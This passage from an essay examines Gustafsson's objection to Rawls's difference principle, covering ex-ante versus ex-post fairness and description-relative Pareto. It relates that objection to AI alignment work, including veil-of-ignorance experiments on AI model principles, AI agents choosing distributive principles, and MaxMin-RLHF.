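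Reciprocity explains why society should choose (6, 6) at point 2, because moving from there to (10, 4) helps Alice at Bob's expense. But it gives no reason to go down at point 1, because if society goes down, the gap between the two people is still 6 points and the poorer one has 3 instead of 4.

Self-respect may offer a better reply. If society takes (10, 4) at point 2, Bob sees it turn down an option that would have given him 6, whereas if society has gone down and Bob loses the toss, he is merely unlucky. Being passed over might harm Bob by more than the point he would have gained, in which case the numbers in the example are wrong. This is probably the best answer a Rawlsian can give to the two-point case, but it depends on the size of the stakes. If we multiply all the numbers by ten, being passed over has to harm Bob by more than ten points.

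### Who counts as everyone

The meaning of "better for everyone" is less clear than it seems behind a veil that hides people's identities. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that a person's expectation can depend on how we pick that person out. In its main example, a doctor has one dose of a medicine for two patients. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. The doctor knows both patients by name but not which of them arrived first. If she gives the whole dose to the first to arrive, each named patient has an expectation of 5, compared with 4 if she splits it. But the patient who arrived first has an expectation of 10, and the one who arrived second has 0. This policy is therefore better for everyone when the patients are described by name, but not when the same two people are described by order of arrival.

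The same is true of Safe and Risky. Alice and Bob each have a higher expectation from Risky, but if we describe them instead as the winner and the loser of the toss, the winner gets 3 and the loser gets 0. So whether the ex-post principle violates ex-ante Pareto depends on how we describe the people.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* considers two ways to repair the Pareto principle. The first counts an option as better for everyone if it is better under at least one description. In nearly all realistic cases, this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism, because we can invent descriptions that are equally likely to fit anybody, such as "the person whose number came up on the die" in a group of six. On this reading, Motchoulski and Smolenski would be right that the objection begs the question. The paper favors the second repair, which requires that the option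 be better under every description. Risky then no longer counts as better for everyone than Safe, so a society that chooses Safe doesn't violate the principle.

The stricter reading would let a society refuse someone even a favourable gamble that concerns only her. In another of the paper's examples, Martha can have either 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 and 0, while Neil gets 15 whatever happens. The gamble raises Martha's expectation and does not affect Neil. But we can describe the two people so that "the H\*" refers to Neil if Martha would win and to Martha if she would lose. The expectation of the H\* is then 7.5 if Martha gambles and 9.5 if she does not, so the strict principle allows the refusal. It still rules out the worst-case version of the difference principle, which ranks Safe above Shared. Everyone gets the same under Shared, so the expectation is 1.5 under any description.

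A party behind the veil can also avoid the problem by asking what Risky is worth to himself, however others may describe him. Whether he is Alice or Bob, he has an even chance of winning the toss, assuming that who he is has nothing to do with how the coin lands. Without that assumption, he might be Alice just when the coin favours Bob, and Bob just when it favours Alice. A very cautious party who took this possibility seriously would choose Safe. But he would need some reason to suspect such a connection, and not knowing his name is hardly a reason.

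None of this affects the two-point case, because what people end up with does not depend on how we describe them. Under any description, each person gets one point more from "up, then (10, 4)" than from going down, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

### Between the two sides

Egalitarians who care about both equal chances and equal results may want to combine the two versions of the difference principle. They could give a weight *w* to the lowest expectation and the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, to the expected level of the worst-off. In the table of four policies, any *w* strictly between 0 and 1 gives Shared a score of 1.5, Risky a score of 1.5*w*, and Fixed a score of 0, which is the order most egalitarians would want.

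The weighted rule does not avoid Gustafsson's objections. Safe scores 1, so society rejects Risky whenever *w* is below two thirds, although Risky gives both people a higher expectation. In the two-point case, society will choose (6, 6) at point 2 whatever the weight. Going up therefore scores 5, and going down scores 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 3*w*. Society goes down whenever *w* is above two thirds, and both people lose a point. At exactly two thirds, society is indifferent in both cases, but a small change to the numbers brings the problem back. For example, if the prize in Risky is only slightly more than 2, a society with that weight rejects Risky.

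Chung, who defended Rawls against Gustafsson in 2021, argued in 2022 that utilitarianism can leave everyone better off than Rawls's principles in an economy whose members differ enough in productive ability. If the parties knew their society would have such an economy, they could choose utilitarianism without settling how to decide under uncertainty.

The result is possible, even though the difference principle is supposed to make the worst-off as well off as they can be, because the Rawlsian society in Chung's model maximises their income, while the model compares societies by welfare. A poor worker may have a slightly higher income in one society and still be worse off because he must work much longer for it. So the model is partly a criticism of Rawls's use of income to measure how well people are doing, and that measure plays no role in Gustafsson's cases.

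Shibata and Wiens's *Utilitarianism does not dominate* (2025) identifies two mistakes in Chung's model. The Rawlsian government in the model chooses an inefficient tax rate when a better one is available, and the model allows people to work a negative amount, which its own assumptions rule out. Chung's main result no longer holds once negative work is excluded. For now, the claim that everyone could do better without the difference principle rests on cases that involve chance, and the two-point case is the hardest of these for a Rawlsian to answer.

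## What the dispute means for choosing AI principles behind a veil

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have used Rawls's theory in two ways. One researcher applied his principles of justice, including the difference principle, to AI systems that do the work of public institutions. A larger group used only the veil of ignorance, asking people behind it to choose the principle that an AI assistant will follow. Gustafsson disputes the claim that people behind the veil would choose the difference principle, so his objection affects both projects, but in different ways.

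### Rawls's principles applied to AI

Rawls meant his principles for the basic structure of society, which includes its constitution, its economy and the other institutions that settle people's rights and life chances. Gabriel (2022) argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* that AI is now part of this structure. Algorithms influence who gets parole, welfare support, a mortgage or public housing, and also change the practices in which they are used. For instance, a low credit score can make a default more likely because lenders charge more for the loan.

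Rawls had two reasons for bringing a practice under principles of justice. Without regulation, many separate transactions may add up to inequalities so large that poor people have to accept whatever terms the rich offer. A practice may also profoundly affect what people can hope for in life. Gabriel thinks both reasons apply to AI systems in areas such as welfare, credit and insurance.

On Gabriel's account, the public must therefore be able to scrutinise and accept the grounds for using such systems, and the systems must respect basic liberties and promote fair equality of opportunity. The difference principle adds a more demanding test, which a system passes only if it leaves the worst-off at least as well off as any alternative design would. A system that makes the worst-off worse off in absolute terms fails, however efficient it is. Gabriel does not think taxing the winners afterwards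 is enough, because a better design might have prevented the inequality, and money does not repair every injury to self-respect.

Gabriel is less sure about systems outside the major institutions, such as search engines. Even the central case depends on what Rawls's basic structure includes, which is disputed. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes one school of thought that limits it to legally coercive institutions, which would exclude private companies.

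The essay takes from Rawls both the difference principle and the idea that people can willingly endorse principles chosen behind a veil. If the parties would reject the difference principle, the demanding test needs other support, perhaps Rawls's appeal to reciprocity. Their rejection would not affect the requirements concerning liberty and opportunity.

### The harvesting experiments

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) studied what people actually choose. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies and kept 2,101 for analysis. They preregistered the two largest studies.

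Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group of four players, each in a separate field. The other three players were computer programs, though in four of the studies the experimenters presented them as human. The experimenters randomly assigned players to dense or sparse fields. The participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that could add to the harvest. Under one principle, the assistant collected trees for the players "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". The other was "Collect as many trees as possible", which in practice meant helping the players with dense fields. Weidinger and colleagues call the first principle prioritarian, but they also describe it as maximising the group's minimum, which makes it a form of the difference principle.

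Some participants knew their field when they chose a principle. The others chose behind the veil, learning their field only afterwards, and most of them chose to help the worst-off. The article reports the veil's effect as an odds ratio, which is the odds of choosing this principle behind the veil divided by the odds without it. The ratio was 9.3 in the first study, with a very wide margin of error, and 2.6 and 2.2 in the two large ones. With a ratio of 2.6, if 50% chose the principle without the veil, about 72% would choose it behind the veil.

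Rawls's parties have no probabilities for their own position, but these participants probably did. The article says the fields were assigned at random, but doesn't say what the experimenters told people about their chances. Anyone who understood that four players would get four fields at random could work out that they had a one in four chance of getting each. That makes the experiment closer to Harsanyi's version of the veil than to Rawls's. The maximising principle also gave every player a higher expected harvest, because it produced more trees in total and each player was equally likely to get any field. The choice was therefore much like the one between Safe and Risky, and most people behind the veil chose the counterpart of Safe.

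Weidinger and colleagues tested whether caution explained participants' choices behind the veil. In the first study, answers to a questionnaire on attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in those choices. Political orientation accounted for at most 2.5%. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choices in their own words accounted for 51.2%. The later studies showed the same pattern. One participant, who had not known which field to expect, wrote, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone".

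The comparison probably exaggerates the role of fairness. Participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the results, and someone who has just voted to help the most disadvantaged will naturally call the decision fair. The participant who wrote about making it "more fair" also started from their own uncertainty, so the remark could express prudence as well as fairness.

In one of two smaller studies, the experimenters told participants that the other players were bots. The veil still made people more likely to help the worst-off, although there was nobody to be fair to. In the other, they replaced the descriptions of the principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" but kept the bar charts of the results, and the veil had no significant effect. That study was small enough to have missed a moderate effect, but some of the earlier result may have come from the words "most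 disadvantaged".

The experimenters also tested whether people stood by their choices by giving each participant a new field at random and asking which principle they would choose for another round. The informative cases are people who had benefited from their principle and would now lose by it. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck with that principle, compared with 30% of those who had chosen it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen to maximise, the figures were 29% for those who had chosen behind the veil and 33% for those who had known their field.

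So most of the people who had backed the maximising principle behind the veil gave it up once it would hurt them. This somewhat supports Rawls's view that the parties should consider whether they could live with their agreement if they turned out to be poor. But the extra round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by sticking with the maximising principle.

Weidinger and colleagues want further studies to cover other uses of AI, other cultures, and a longer list of principles, including one that maximises the total above a guaranteed minimum. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and Gabriel called the work a proof of concept with a fairly small British sample, and said experiments like theirs cannot replace democratic decisions.

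### More principles, and AI agents behind the veil

A longer list of principles may change the result a good deal. In an earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students had to agree unanimously on one of four principles for distributing income, and their pay depended on the choice. Only one group chose to maximise the lowest income. Twenty-three chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum income, which is close to what Rawls called restricted utility.

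In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with groups of AI agents. They had language models play university students and debate the principles in turns for symbolic payoffs. They also compared Chinese with American models in separate runs.

| Principle agreed on | Human groups | AI groups, main run | Chinese models | American models |
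|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum income | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Highest average income | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Highest average above a floor | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Highest average with limited inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The main run looks like a more unanimous version of the human result, but the Chinese models chose the highest minimum almost as often as the average with a floor. A developer who consulted AI agents behind a veil could therefore get a different principle by changing the model. Language also mattered, since 15 of 34 groups failed to agree when the agents worked in Spanish, compared with 4 of 34 in English.

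Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful about using language models as choosers behind the veil, because they have no class, race or life history to forget. Neuman proposes testing them under several conditions. In some, the model is told only that it could occupy any position. In others, it is told that it has an equal chance of being each person, or that its chances depend on the size of each group. Separating these conditions is useful because, as Neuman points out, equal chances lead an expected-utility maximiser to Harsanyi's conclusion. It would also avoid the doubt that arose about what the harvesting participants believed.

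A language model is an odd substitute for one of Rawls's parties, because the parties choose principles to protect their own interests and a model has no income to lose. Its choice may reflect moral judgements in its training data or the preferences of the company that trained it, but it is poor evidence that a principle is in anybody's interest.

### What people choose and what rational parties would choose

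Gustafsson's claim is about what self-interested parties have reason to choose. Most people's readiness to help the worst-off does not refute it, because people can misjudge their interests or care about something else. His argument also does not imply that an online sample will choose to maximise. Rawls and Harsanyi were both mainly arguing about what it would be rational to choose, although Weidinger and colleagues present them as making rival predictions about people's choices.

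The objection is relevant to the step from "people chose this behind a veil" to "an AI system should follow it". This connection is an inference from the two papers and is stated in neither. Weidinger and colleagues do not cite Gustafsson, whose article appeared before their experiments.

Someone might take that step because a principle chosen behind a veil serves each person's interests, whoever they turn out to be, so nobody has grounds for complaint. This is how Rawls answered the slaveholder. The experiments give this reasoning little support. If participants were moved by fairness, they were not choosing as Rawls's parties do, and their choice does not show that the principle was good for each of them, especially since it gave each of them a lower expected harvest.

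But the veil may instead be meant to remove bias so that people can judge fairly. Weidinger and colleagues mostly defend it this way, as a process that draws on people's sense of fairness instead of their self-interest. Gustafsson's objection then matters much less. A fair-minded person may accept a lower expectation for everyone to avoid leaving someone far behind, and a selfish person's refusal to do so would not count against that choice. Motchoulski and Smolenski similarly rank fairness above rationality in the original position.

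This seems the better way to understand the experiments, but it gives up something Rawls wanted, because a developer can no longer tell a dissatisfied user that she would have agreed to the principle for her own sake. The developer can say only that people who did not know their position thought the principle was fair. In the harvesting game, that judgement may have depended on how the experimenters described the options.

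### Outcomes, expectations and repeated choices

On either view of the veil, someone still has to turn "help the worst-off" into an instruction. In *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) acknowledge that the effects of the two principles were fairly clear in the harvesting game but will not always be. An assistant in ordinary use acts repeatedly, with chance events in between, so its designers must choose between the ex-post and ex-ante versions of the principle.

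Computer scientists draw the same distinction. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a paper on where to place a shared facility, compares minimizing the highest expected cost that anyone faces, max E[*c*ᵢ], with minimizing the expected cost of whoever turns out to fare worst, E[max *c*ᵢ]. *Fair Prophets* (2026) finds that the ex-ante and ex-post objectives lead to sharply different policies when an allocator must make irrevocable decisions before seeing what comes later.

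One method of training language models already uses a worst-off rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, developers fit a reward model that predicts these judgements, and they then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. With a single reward model, the largest group of judges tends to dominate. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead fit a separate reward model for each group. They look for the policy π that maximises

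min over groups *u* of E[*r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*)],

where *r*ᵤ(*x*, *y*) is the reward to group *u* from answer *y* to prompt *x*. (They also subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model.) Since the minimum applies to expected rewards, this is an ex-ante rule. A group may get some very bad answers as long as its average holds up.

The method can also fail the people it is meant to help. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested it on film reviews, where a majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority's results came close to the majority's only when the minority made up about a fifth of the population, because a smaller group supplies too little data to train an accurate reward model. Their own method, which also learns from what the groups have in common, improved win rates by up to 20%.

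Training of this kind selects a whole policy before any user asks a question. In Gustafsson's terms, it resembles the resolute ex-ante version, with the time of training as the fixed point. An assistant that reapplies the rule at every step is in a different position. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for judging fairness by people's expected returns, and notes that this judgement applies to a whole course of action and cannot be split into rewards for each step. Yet according to *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025), standard measures of welfare cover a single point in time and leave out earlier allocations.

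A two-round harvest example, which is not from any of these papers, shows why this matters. Mia and Leo will each gather 4 trees by their own work. Between the rounds, rain will fall on either Mia's field or Leo's, with equal probability. In round 2, the assistant can work in the watered field, which brings its owner 8 more trees, or divide its time, which brings each player only 2 more. In round 1, its only decision is whether to use one tree from each player to build a machine that will take over in round 2 and work in the watered field, also for 8 trees. The table lists Mia's total first in each pair and leaves out plans that treat the two players differently.

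| Plan | Rain on Mia's field | Rain on Leo's field | Each player's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the machine | 11, 3 | 3, 11 | 7 |
| Don't build, then divide time | 6, 6 | 6, 6 | 6 |
| Don't build, then work in the watered field | 12, 4 | 4, 12 | 8 |

An assistant that looks at final outcomes will not build the machine and will divide its time after the rain. Both players get 6, although each could have had an expected 8.

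Suppose the designers tell the assistant to raise the lowest expectation instead. Once the rain has fallen there is no uncertainty left, so it too will divide its time in round 2, because the owner of the dry field then gets 6 trees instead of 4. The assistant can predict this in round 1. Each player can therefore expect 6 trees if it leaves the machine unbuilt and 7 if it builds it, so it builds it. The machine stops the assistant from following its own principle later, but wherever the rain falls, both players end up with one tree fewer than if the assistant had built nothing and worked in the watered field.

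The maximising assistant avoids this waste, since its best plan yields 16 trees in all. A resolute ex-ante assistant also avoids it, but must then pass over the owner of the dry field. Its designers also have to say when the plan begins, which is awkward if players join halfway through or the game runs longer than expected. The instruction in Weidinger and colleagues' experiment gives no guidance about the machine at the start of round 1, because neither player is disadvantaged then.

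Here it makes little difference whether the veil serves self-interest or fair judgement. A fair-minded person might well prefer 6 trees each to a gamble on 12 or 4, and could defend the outcome-based assistant on that ground. The machine is much harder to defend as fair, because it leaves the gap between the players at 8 trees and gives the poorer one 3 instead of 4. Weidinger and colleagues showed participants the results of a single round. A later experiment could show people two rounds like these before they choose, and test whether those who want to help the worst-off still want an assistant that builds the machine.
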